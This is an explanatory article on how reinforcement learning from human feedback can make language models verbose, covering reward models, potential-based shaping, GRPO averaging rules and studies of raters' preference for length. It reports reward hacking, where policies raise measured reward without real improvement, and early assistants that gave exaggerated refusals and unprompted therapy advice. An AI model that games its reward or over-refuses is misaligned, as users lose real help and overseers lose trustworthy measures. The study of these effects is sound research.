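# Rewarding helpful engagement in language models, and the risk of over-rewarding elaboration

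## How a language model is trained with rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, and developers turn the comparisons into scores and train the model to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. Developers use RLHF to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that does what people ask. However, answers that are longer, warmer or more decorated than the reader needs often score higher too. This raises the questions of how much more helpful rewards make a model, how much unneeded elaboration they add, and whether a designer can get the helpfulness without the elaboration.

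Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One answer is two sentences long: "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it in a sealed container, and reheat it until it steams all the way through." Another gives the same advice in six paragraphs, adding a compliment on the question, an explanation that the spores of a common bacterium survive boiling and multiply in warm rice, a comparison of bags and tubs, suggestions for dishes to make with the leftovers, and an offer to plan the week's meals. Which answer should score higher depends on who is asking. Someone who only wants to put away some rice loses a minute to the long answer, but someone about to cook for a school canteen may get more from the paragraph on bacteria than from everything else in either answer. The score often comes from a paid rater who has no need for the advice.

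### Shaping and reinforcement

The vocabulary comes from animal psychology. The American behaviourist B. F. Skinner called something a positive reinforcer if presenting it after a behaviour makes that behaviour more likely, as food does for a hungry pigeon. Negative reinforcement, unlike punishment, also makes a behaviour more likely, but by removing something unpleasant. Shaping means reinforcing closer and closer approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* traces the word to Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals", and Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, reports that Skinner first shaped a behaviour by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill.

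A trainer can teach a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall by first giving it food for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving towards it, then only for bringing its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. The peck may have been very unlikely at the start, but a hungry bird usually learns it in two or three minutes. Skinner noticed that people also do this to each other by accident. A busy mother who misses quiet requests and answers loud ones makes her child louder, and once she is used to the new level, she answers only still louder calls. Raters who slightly favour the fuller of two answers, thousands of times over, may train a language model to elaborate more in much the same way.

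Machine learning borrowed both terms and changed them a little. In reinforcement learning a reward is a number, and training adjusts a program so that its behaviour earns more of it. Reward shaping means adding terms to that number to guide the program towards a wanted behaviour, for instance a small bonus for asking a question when the request is unclear. Skinner's trainer kept moving the standard as the bird improved, whereas a designer may write the extra term once and leave it in place. (One theorem, on "potential-based" terms, identifies additions that leave the best behaviour unchanged.)

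Rewards work differently in language models than in animals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them, and it then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The company uses the ratings to calculate changes to the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds. The model does not receive a rating as a pigeon receives grain, and it does not need to feel hunger or enjoyment for the reward to work. The effect also lasts after the ratings stop, whereas a pigeon that gets no more food eventually stops pecking. Skinner refused to explain reinforcement by pleasure and defined it by its effect on the frequency of behaviour, and that definition also applies to language models.

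### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Developers then usually show it examples of good answers to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Zhou, in a series on these later stages of training, contrasts this imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and is told which attempts were better. People make these judgments because, as RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* points out, many goals are easy for a person to judge but hard to write down as an exact reward. For example, most people can choose the better of two replies about rice, even though nobody has a formula for a good one.

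*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a model called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and then rank answers sampled from models. Each ranking covered four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs to compare. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used conversations instead. A crowdworker chatted with the model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant.

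The comparisons then serve to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The link between the numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives the long rice answer 2.0 and the short one 1.2. The difference is 0.8 and e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the predicted chance that raters will choose the long answer is 1 / (1 + 0.45), or about 69%. Only the difference affects the prediction, so scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same result, and equal scores always give 50%.

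Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Here the loss is 0.37 if the rater picks the long answer and 1.17 if the rater picks the short one, which leads to a larger adjustment toward the rater's choice. The calculation doesn't record why the rater chose an answer, so the bacteria, the recipes and the compliment all get some of the credit. Over many comparisons, a feature unrelated to people's choices should average out, but one that tends to accompany the winning answers will not, whether or not it was the reason they won.

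A reward model is also only as good as the human judgments it is trained on. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training data just under 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. The researchers had told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work.

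### Training the policy

The last stage of RLHF trains the model that will answer users. Researchers call this model the policy because it can be seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needs prompts but no new human labels, so it can continue long after the raters have finished.

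Left to itself the process may drift into odd text that happens to score well. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model that the policy started as. For a single answer, the quantity that training raises is

reward − β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

where β sets the strength of the brake. (The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, hence "KL".) Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. If training has made the long rice answer 22,000 times likelier than it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 10 and the penalty 0.2. The long answer led by 0.8, so it would still be well ahead if the short one had not moved. Bai and colleagues used a far weaker setting, 0.001, and remarked that the penalty might be wholly unnecessary.

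Bai and colleagues did test what happens when optimization goes far. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, trained a policy against one of the two, and scored its answers with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that some of the later gain was reward hacking, a rise in the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the test can miss flaws that both reward models share. Both halves of the data came from the same group of workers, so if those workers preferred long answers, both reward models could learn that preference and their scores would still agree.

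Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of judgment without a separate reward model. It trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference. *Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Park, 2026) places DPO directly after RLHF in a university course.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The scores can come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

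In best-of-N selection, a program samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, which need not change the policy. Bai and colleagues mostly used N = 16. The RLHF Book treats rejection sampling, a closely related method, as using the reward model to filter the current model's answers. If the reward model gives higher rewards to longer answers because of their length, users will see longer answers even though nobody has trained the policy with that reward model.

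### Help, elaboration and time in the chat

Helpful engagement is behaviour that advances the user's goal, such as answering fully, asking a question necessary for the task or making a relevant suggestion. Elaboration is whatever an answer contains beyond the direct response. Verbosity is elaboration that isn't worth reading. Most of the six-paragraph rice answer is elaboration, but how much of it is verbosity depends on the reader. The passage on bacteria is useful to the canteen cook but is verbosity for the person at the freezer who already knows to cool rice fast.

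Ouyang and colleagues made a similar distinction in the instructions for their final evaluations. Labellers were to count clear language as helpful, along with asking for clarification of a confusing request, not being "overly long or rambling", and not repeating information from the question. A short answer or a clarifying question can therefore be helpful. The instructions changed during the project, so this version is poor evidence of what labellers had in mind when they supplied the training data.

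None of this depends on how long a person stays in the chat. Someone who reads two sentences, freezes the rice and closes the window has got all the help they needed in ten seconds. A reward for minutes or messages would score that conversation low, and would give a higher score to one in which a muddled answer led to five follow-up questions. In 2025 OpenAI described its reward signals as covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules and liked by users. It listed usage patterns separately, among the things it examined when it tried a new model on a small number of users. Whether users like an answer is more closely related to whether it helped them than time spent is, though the two don't always match.

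### The assistants of 2022

Two projects in 2022 established reward training as the way to make a language model helpful. In one of them, labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Both results include the benefit of imitating demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model trained only on demonstrations, which is a closer measure of what the reward stage added. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the prompt contained everything needed. All the preference figures come from labellers reading other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller's idea of what the user wanted could differ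 from the user's own.

Anthropic also trained its assistant to be harmless, using data from crowdworkers who tried to provoke bad replies and marked the worse one. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the company's follow-up, reports that the earlier experiments significantly improved how well models followed instructions, and that training on both helpfulness and harmlessness data also made them much more harmless. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues asked readers to treat this result with caution.

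Both projects also produced models that wrote unnecessary text. At an earlier stage of Anthropic's work, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and advised users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. InstructGPT could still give long, hedging answers to simple questions. These observations don't show how common the problem was or whether the reward caused it, although Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) later found in *A Long Way to Go* that RLHF often does make answers longer.

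## Theory: when a reward for helpfulness becomes a reward for length

Training can lengthen answers because long answers score higher than their content merits, or because of the rule that turns scores into policy updates. Algebra is enough to show how both effects arise. A 1999 theorem about reinforcement learning in general identifies the bonuses a designer can add to a reward without changing which behaviour is best.

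### Bonuses that change nothing

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked with the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent in some state takes an action, which brings it to a new state and earns a reward, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t times its size. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number, and adds this term to the reward for each step:

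F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Whatever Φ the designer chooses, the best policies with the extra term are exactly the best policies without it. The reason is that the terms cancel along the way. Over three steps, from state s₀ to state s₃, the discounted total of the bonus is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the start and the end cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't change where it started. All routes from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so the best route doesn't change.

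*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), university lecture slides on the theorem, gives a more general proof. The extra term lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(state), so it can't change their order. Policies that were nearly best also remain nearly best. Learning becomes easy if Φ is close to the highest total reward the agent can still obtain from each state, because the agent can then judge each step immediately from the bonus.

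In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the best-known bonus that fails the test. They wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted by Klassen, the agent was rewarded for getting closer to the goal but not penalised for moving away. It ended up riding around its starting point in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward again on every lap.

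In Klassen's simplified version, every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward is then worth +2 and a move back −1, so going forward and back again gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough collects more than the goal is worth. To repair the bonus, the designer can give successive positions the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. The bonus for moving forward is still 3, but moving back now loses an extra 3, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

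Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy earn the most reward. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call this a partial converse because the proof assumes that the transition dynamics are "complete". The proof therefore doesn't show that every other bonus does harm in every task. For example, a bonus for moving forward is harmless on a one-way street. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

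### The same test for text

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Because the text only grows, the policy can never return to an earlier state, so it cannot collect reward by repeating a loop of states. But it can nearly always add another sentence, and if each token or detail earns a bonus, the total can keep growing until the answer reaches the maximum length.

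A bonus per token counts as potential-based shaping only if the total bonus is subtracted at the end of the answer. Suppose the potential Φ is 0.003 times the number of tokens written so far, and γ is 1. Each new token raises Φ by 0.003 and earns 0.003, as the formula requires. The theorem also requires a final potential of zero, so a 300-token answer must lose 0.9 on its last step. If this deduction is left out, the bonus no longer cancels and longer answers earn more. The same is true of a bonus for each example, source or suggestion.

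RLHF usually scores a whole answer at once, so the only states are the prompt and the end of the answer, where the potential is zero. The shaping term is then −Φ(prompt). *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that potential-based shaping in this setting is exactly a shift that depends on the prompt alone. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question about freezing rice has no effect, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores and GRPO subtracts the group's average. A bonus that depends on the answer can change which answer is best.

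Length penalties also fail the test, and they must fail it to correct a reward model that scores long answers too highly. Under the theorem, a potential-based term preserves whatever the original reward favours, including its mistakes, so the long answers would still rank highest. Only a term that changes the order of answers can correct the error.

The theorem is more useful in practice for whole conversations, which have several steps. Suppose a designer wants the policy to ask a question when a request is unclear, and adds 0.2 to the reward for every question. Like the bicycle, the policy can then collect the added reward repeatedly, here by asking question after question. In a potential-based version, Φ could measure how clear the request is so far. A question would earn something only if the user's reply made the request clearer, and the policy would give back the total when the conversation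 ended. This might help the policy discover useful questions sooner, but it would not increase their total reward. A designer who thinks the original reward undervalues questions therefore needs a term without the theorem's guarantee.

### What a small excess does to the policy

The theorem is about which policy is best, but RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one answer. The policy that maximizes reward minus KL penalty has a simple form:

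probability after training ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

To derive this, write π for the trained policy's probabilities, π₀ for the starting ones and r for the reward. The quantity to maximize is the sum over all answers of

π × [r − β log(π / π₀)]

which is the same as −β × π × log[π / (π₀ × exp(r/β))]. Let Z be the sum of π₀ × exp(r/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z turns those products into a set of probabilities, p, and the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, p). Nothing the policy does affects Z. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and p are identical, so the best choice is π = p. A shift that depends only on the prompt multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which disappears on dividing by Z.

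Suppose a question has two equally good answers, one 200 tokens longer than the other, and the starting model writes the long one 20% of the time. If the reward model gives 0.3 more reward per 100 tokens than the content justifies, the long answer scores 0.6 higher. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(0.6/0.2) = e³, or about 20. Those odds rise from 1:4 to about 5:1, which raises the long answer's share to 83%.

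The table gives the share of the long answer after training for different true values and length penalties.

| True value of the long answer compared with the short one | No penalty | Penalty of 0.3 per 100 tokens | Penalty of 0.5 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 lower | 40% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Equal | 83% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.4 higher | 97% | 65% | 20% |

A penalty of 0.3 per 100 tokens exactly cancels the excess. Equally good answers keep their original shares, and a long answer that is truly worth 0.4 more rises to 65%. With a penalty of 0.5, the long answer loses 0.4 more than it should. Its share falls to 3% when the two answers are equally good and stays at 20% when it is better by 0.4, so training doesn't promote the better answer. With no penalty, a long answer that is worse by 0.4 doubles its share. Too large a penalty removes useful detail and too small a penalty leaves padding,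 and the formula doesn't favour either mistake.

With answers of many lengths, the effect can be much larger. An excess reward of 0.3 per 100 tokens multiplies an answer's weight by e^1.5, or about 4.5, for every 100 tokens it contains. Suppose the probability of each length in the starting model halves with every additional 100 tokens. After training, it will more than double with every additional 100 tokens, and the most likely length will be the longest the developer allows. This is an extreme case, since a real reward model probably won't add the same excess at every length.

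The result also depends heavily on β. The value of 0.2 here is ten times what Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT. With their 0.02, an excess of 0.03 per 100 tokens would take the long answer to 83%. However, rewards have no natural unit, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it. Ng and colleagues could treat this as harmless because they had no KL penalty. Here, doubling the rewards would raise the long answer from 83% to 99% without changing the order of the answers. All these figures describe the end point of ideal training, and actual training may stop well before it.

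### Averaging over answers or over tokens

A reward with no preference for length can still produce longer answers, depending on how the training program averages. When GRPO compares an answer with the rest of its group, the result is a number called the advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient, the direction that increases expected reward fastest, is therefore A times a sum with one term per token, so each token in the answer gets the full weight A.

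The original version of GRPO divides each answer's sum by the number of tokens in the answer, then averages over the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division introduces a bias. Each token gets the weight A / length, and training behaves as if that were the answer's score. Training therefore favours shorter right answers, because A is positive and dividing it by a smaller length gives a higher score. It also favours longer wrong answers, because A is negative and dividing it by a greater length brings the score closer to zero.

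Per-token averaging instead adds up the entries for all the answers and divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, so every token has the same weight, whatever the length of its answer. For example, a group might contain four answers to a maths question, with one right and one wrong answer at 100 tokens and one of each at 400. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones.

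| Answer | Per-answer averaging: weight of each token | Per-answer averaging: whole answer | Per-token averaging: weight of each token | Per-token averaging: whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.25 | +0.001 | +0.1 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.0006 | +0.25 | +0.001 | +0.4 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.25 | −0.001 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.0006 | −0.25 | −0.001 | −0.4 |

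The effect is clearest where an answer could either stop or continue. Suppose the two wrong answers share their first 99 tokens, then one stops and the other continues for another 300. Per-answer averaging lowers the probability of stopping four times as strongly as that of continuing, so the policy drifts towards longer answers even though both earned the same reward. If both answers are right, per-answer averaging raises the probability of stopping four times as strongly, and the policy drifts towards shorter answers. Per-token averaging weights stopping and continuing equally in both cases.

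We can't tell from the algebra alone whether answers get longer overall. The positive and negative advantages in any group add up to zero, so the pressure to shorten right answers may partly offset the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared GRPO with a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by the length of each answer. Answers got longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks.

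This supports the algebra, but Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length averaging. The evidence also comes from mathematics with automatically checked answers, not from conversation. Responses still grew longer under Dr. GRPO, which suggests that some of the extra length came with better reasoning. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models on only right or only wrong answers, then repeated the experiments with the unbiased version of GRPO. The pattern of performance stayed the same, so the averaging rule did not explain the differences in accuracy between the two kinds of training.

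The bias also appears in code for PPO, the older algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO programs and found that all five divided by the length of the answer, although PPO's own formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, the earlier stage in which models learn to predict text. Dividing by length does no harm there because every training passage has the same length.

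Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a small preference about length. *EFRame* (2025) describes how, when a reward combines correctness with a length term, the length term alone determines the advantages if a group's answers are all right or all wrong. For example, suppose a group has four wrong answers, two of 100 tokens and two of 400, and the penalty is only 0.0001 per token. The rewards are −0.01 and −0.04, and after the division the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as those between right and wrong answers in the earlier example. Training then strongly reinforces the shorter wrong answers. A tiny bonus for length would instead reinforce the longer ones. By the same arithmetic, if a reward model scores long answers slightly higher, that difference could dominate the advantages whenever a group's answers are about equally good.

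The two sources of length can therefore interact in chat training. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, many of them will have positive advantages, and per-answer averaging will weaken the push towards each of their tokens. Switching to per-token averaging would remove a bias from the update, but it might make the chatbot wordier because the policy would then follow the faulty reward more closely.

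### A disagreement about the remedy

Verma (2026) gives the opposite advice in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book based on training runs with one or a few GPUs. Verma blames per-token averaging for rambling answers and recommends per-answer averaging when a model writes more without becoming more accurate. Verma also says Dr. GRPO was built to remove this length bias, but Liu and colleagues traced the bias that Dr. GRPO targets to per-answer averaging.

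The disagreement is about whether a fair rule gives equal weight to answers or to tokens. Verma is right that under per-token averaging, a long answer influences the update more than a short one. In the table, the 400-token answers have four times the total weight of the 100-token ones. Verma concludes that averaging within each answer first removes the advantage of length, because every answer then counts once.

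But giving a long answer more total weight doesn't reward length. If one wrong answer is four times as long as another, its total penalty is four times as large, so each token gets the same penalty in both. The gradient of expected reward has this form because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term for each token. Verma also writes that per-token averaging spreads a long wrong answer's penalty thinly over many tokens, but the code in the same chapter gives each token a weight that doesn't depend on the answer's length. The recommended per-answer version dilutes the penalty instead.

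Verma gets this right in an earlier chapter of the book, describing Dr. GRPO as preventing extra length from diluting the penalty for a wrong answer. Verma also praises a related method, DAPO, for averaging over all the tokens in a batch. The book usefully cautions that "token-level loss" can mean different calculations in different programs, but its description of DAPO's averaging matches the per-token code that Verma warns against in the later chapter. Verma describes two runs that differed only in the averaging, one drifting towards concise answers and the other towards rambling, but gives no figures for them.

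Liu and colleagues are therefore right about which rule introduces a length bias. Per-answer averaging may still have practical advantages. When a few very long answers dominate a batch, the update depends on few samples and may be noisy, and giving each answer equal weight limits their influence. A developer whose reward model overrates long answers may also find that per-answer averaging keeps answers shorter, for the reason given above. In that case one error partly cancels another, and the benefit could disappear with a different reward model or mix of prompts. Per-token averaging isn't quite exact either, because it divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, so each token gets less weight when the batch's answers are long. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

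### How large the bias is in practice

The worked example relies on an excess of 0.3 per 100 tokens, a number we can't derive from theory. It depends on what raters chose and what a particular reward model learned from their choices, and it may differ between a request for a recipe and a request for a proof. Even a large set of comparisons may not reveal it. If raters usually prefer the longer answer, a reward for length and a reward for the useful content of long answers can explain their choices equally well. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a designer can't confirm from standard benchmark scores that they have removed this kind of bias.

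The effect on users also depends on how often the starting model writes long answers, how large the reward is relative to β, and how long training continues. An excess reward of 0.3 per 100 tokens could leave one policy almost unchanged and push another to its maximum length. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect, starting with how strongly raters prefer longer answers and how closely the learned rewards follow length.

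## Human and automated judgments: what raters reward

People make some of the comparisons used to train reward models, and language models make others. Both tend to favour longer answers, although some studies find only a small effect. A more basic problem is that people don't give rewards the way reinforcement learning assumes.

### Praise as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked whether people use rewards as incentives or as messages. Suppose a dog owner wants her dog to follow a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds, and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If the dog takes the biscuit to mean "yes, that way", it will reach the house, but if it only wants biscuits, it can earn more by walking back and forth, because each step back lets it repeat a rewarded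 step. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle circled its starting point for the same reason.

In the first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles, with the house in one corner and a garden covering four of the tiles. Each participant watched 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The feedback from 36 participants contained at least one loop that a dog could repeat for a net gain. One such loop, up the path and back through the garden to the start, earned an average of 1.2 points, where treats counted as 1 and a shock as −1. The results were much the same when a new group could use only physical rewards and punishments, or only words.

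A second set of experiments tested whether people behave differently when they can watch a single dog improve. Participants trained a dog that got better on a fixed schedule, whatever they did. They gave smaller rewards as it improved, but still rewarded the steps along the way after seven days of perfect behaviour. By then the total reward for the loop through the garden was no longer significantly above zero.

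In one study, 540 people trained learning algorithms that appeared on screen as dogs or as a small boy. Some of the algorithms maximised reward, and others treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted. All of them learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as evidence consistently finished the task. The reward-maximisers tended to stay on the path collecting praise. A simulated teacher that gave large rewards only for arrival, and punished wrong turns, could train every algorithm, so the task was not too hard for the reward-maximisers. The human teachers did not reduce their praise when a learner exploited it. In one version of the experiment, they gave slightly more praise to the algorithms that planned ahead, which are better at exploiting it.

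RLHF treats human judgments in both of these ways. Fitting a reward model uses people's choices as evidence of what they want, much as the participants expected their learners to. The policy is then trained to maximise the resulting score, like the dog that only wants biscuits. Raters who compare finished answers can't create the dog's loop, but a rater who picks the long rice answer for its warning about bacteria may still reward extra text of any kind. The participants also gave less praise once the dog knew its task, whereas a reward model gives the same credit for the same feature until developers retrain it. Ho and colleagues did not study text, so this is only an analogy.

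### How often the longer answer wins

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with what they actually rated highly. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey hadn't asked about it. Among answers to the same prompt, and controlling for which model wrote them, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.93 points higher, and in refusals and disclaimers with a rating 2.14 points lower. When participants later chose between two answers from the same model, they still favoured longer answers, but less strongly (1.84).

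Such averages are a poor guide to any one choice. The weights from the first ratings correctly predicted which of the two later answers a participant would prefer only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that the chosen answers in its preference data were consistently but only slightly longer on average, and that length alone could not reliably separate them from the rejected ones.

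*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how difficult it is to interpret a preference for the longer answer. Its annotators compared outputs of different quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. They favoured the better output 66.9% of the time, so the longer output also won about two thirds of the time. They can't have relied on length alone, because they would then have chosen the better output almost every time. But since length and quality almost always went together, the original comparisons can't show how much of the annotators' preference was for each.

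Raters don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The judgments of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of later tests. When two answers are about equally good, raters may judge by length, which they can see before they start reading.

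Eye movements might show whether raters read the extra text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) pairs annotators' preference judgments with estimates of where they looked. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, the annotator's attention was concentrated on an odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon. The remark was in the answer the annotator chose, but it seems unlikely to be the reason for the choice.

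### Questions that call for detail

A cleaner test varies length while keeping the content the same. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) cite earlier studies in which people and language models often preferred the longer of two answers with the same content. They describe how to build such pairs by adding filler, redundant phrases or repeated sentences to an answer without changing its meaning. They also build pairs in which both answers are about the same length, but one has lost detail or contains different facts.

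For the rice question, the first method would stretch "Yes. Cool it quickly" into a paragraph with no further advice. A rater who preferred the paragraph would be rewarding length. The second method would replace the passage on bacteria with generalities of equal length, and a rater who preferred the original would be rewarding content. Neither method is perfect. *JudgmentBench* warns that rewriting an output to reach a target word count may change its quality in other ways.

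Whether people want a long answer also depends on the question. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) calls a question length-sensitive if people typically want a longer, more detailed answer to it, such as a request to "Explain to me like I'm five". A question is length-neutral if a direct answer is enough, as with "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" By these definitions, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" is probably length-neutral, and "How should a school canteen store cooked rice?" is probably length-sensitive.

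Bu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on pairs of answers and found that it disagreed with human raters in 64% of the length-neutral comparisons but only 19% of the length-sensitive ones. However, they sorted the comparisons by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by asking readers how much detail each question needed. If the longer answer usually won in the length-sensitive group, a reward model that simply favoured length would do well there and badly in the other group. The result is good evidence that the reward model followed length too closely, but weaker evidence that certain questions call for detail. They also found that human ratings followed length more closely in some subjects than in others among academia, cooking, baking and law, which supports building a reward model that adapts the weight of length to the question. In *Abstract Priorities,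 Concrete Rewards*, length counted for more when the user's prompt was long or the topic was controversial.

Sometimes a reader has good reason to want the longer answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined what models leave out when they have a stored note that the user likes short answers. The researchers counted the items in each answer that were critical to the user's decision and those that were optional. The table gives the results for three of the five models.

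| Model | Median words, without and with the note | Critical items included | Optional items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 and 84 | 88% and 70% | 45% and 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 and 152 | 96% and 89% | 61% and 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 and 144 | 94% and 87% | 57% and 41% |

Most of the loss came from the answers being shorter. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the models kept critical items more often than optional ones, but they still dropped some critical items. GLM's longer answers included 7 percentage points more of the critical items and used 114 more words, while DeepSeek's used 378 more words for the same gain. A rater who always prefers the longer answer will therefore often get more useful information, but may also reward a lot of other text. A rater who doesn't know which items are critical also can't easily tell when an answer is long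 enough.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to choose between answers or score them. These judges also tend to favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined how AI judges ranked medical answers. It compared each judge's rankings of answers to the same question, controlling for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. In one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. In a set of conversations, the improvement was between 1.66 and 3 places, depending on the number of turns.

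These comparisons don't hold content constant, so a longer medical answer may also be better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes splitting an AI judge's preference into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which does depend on length. On this account, a judge may prefer a long answer because it contains more information, whether or not the reader needs it.

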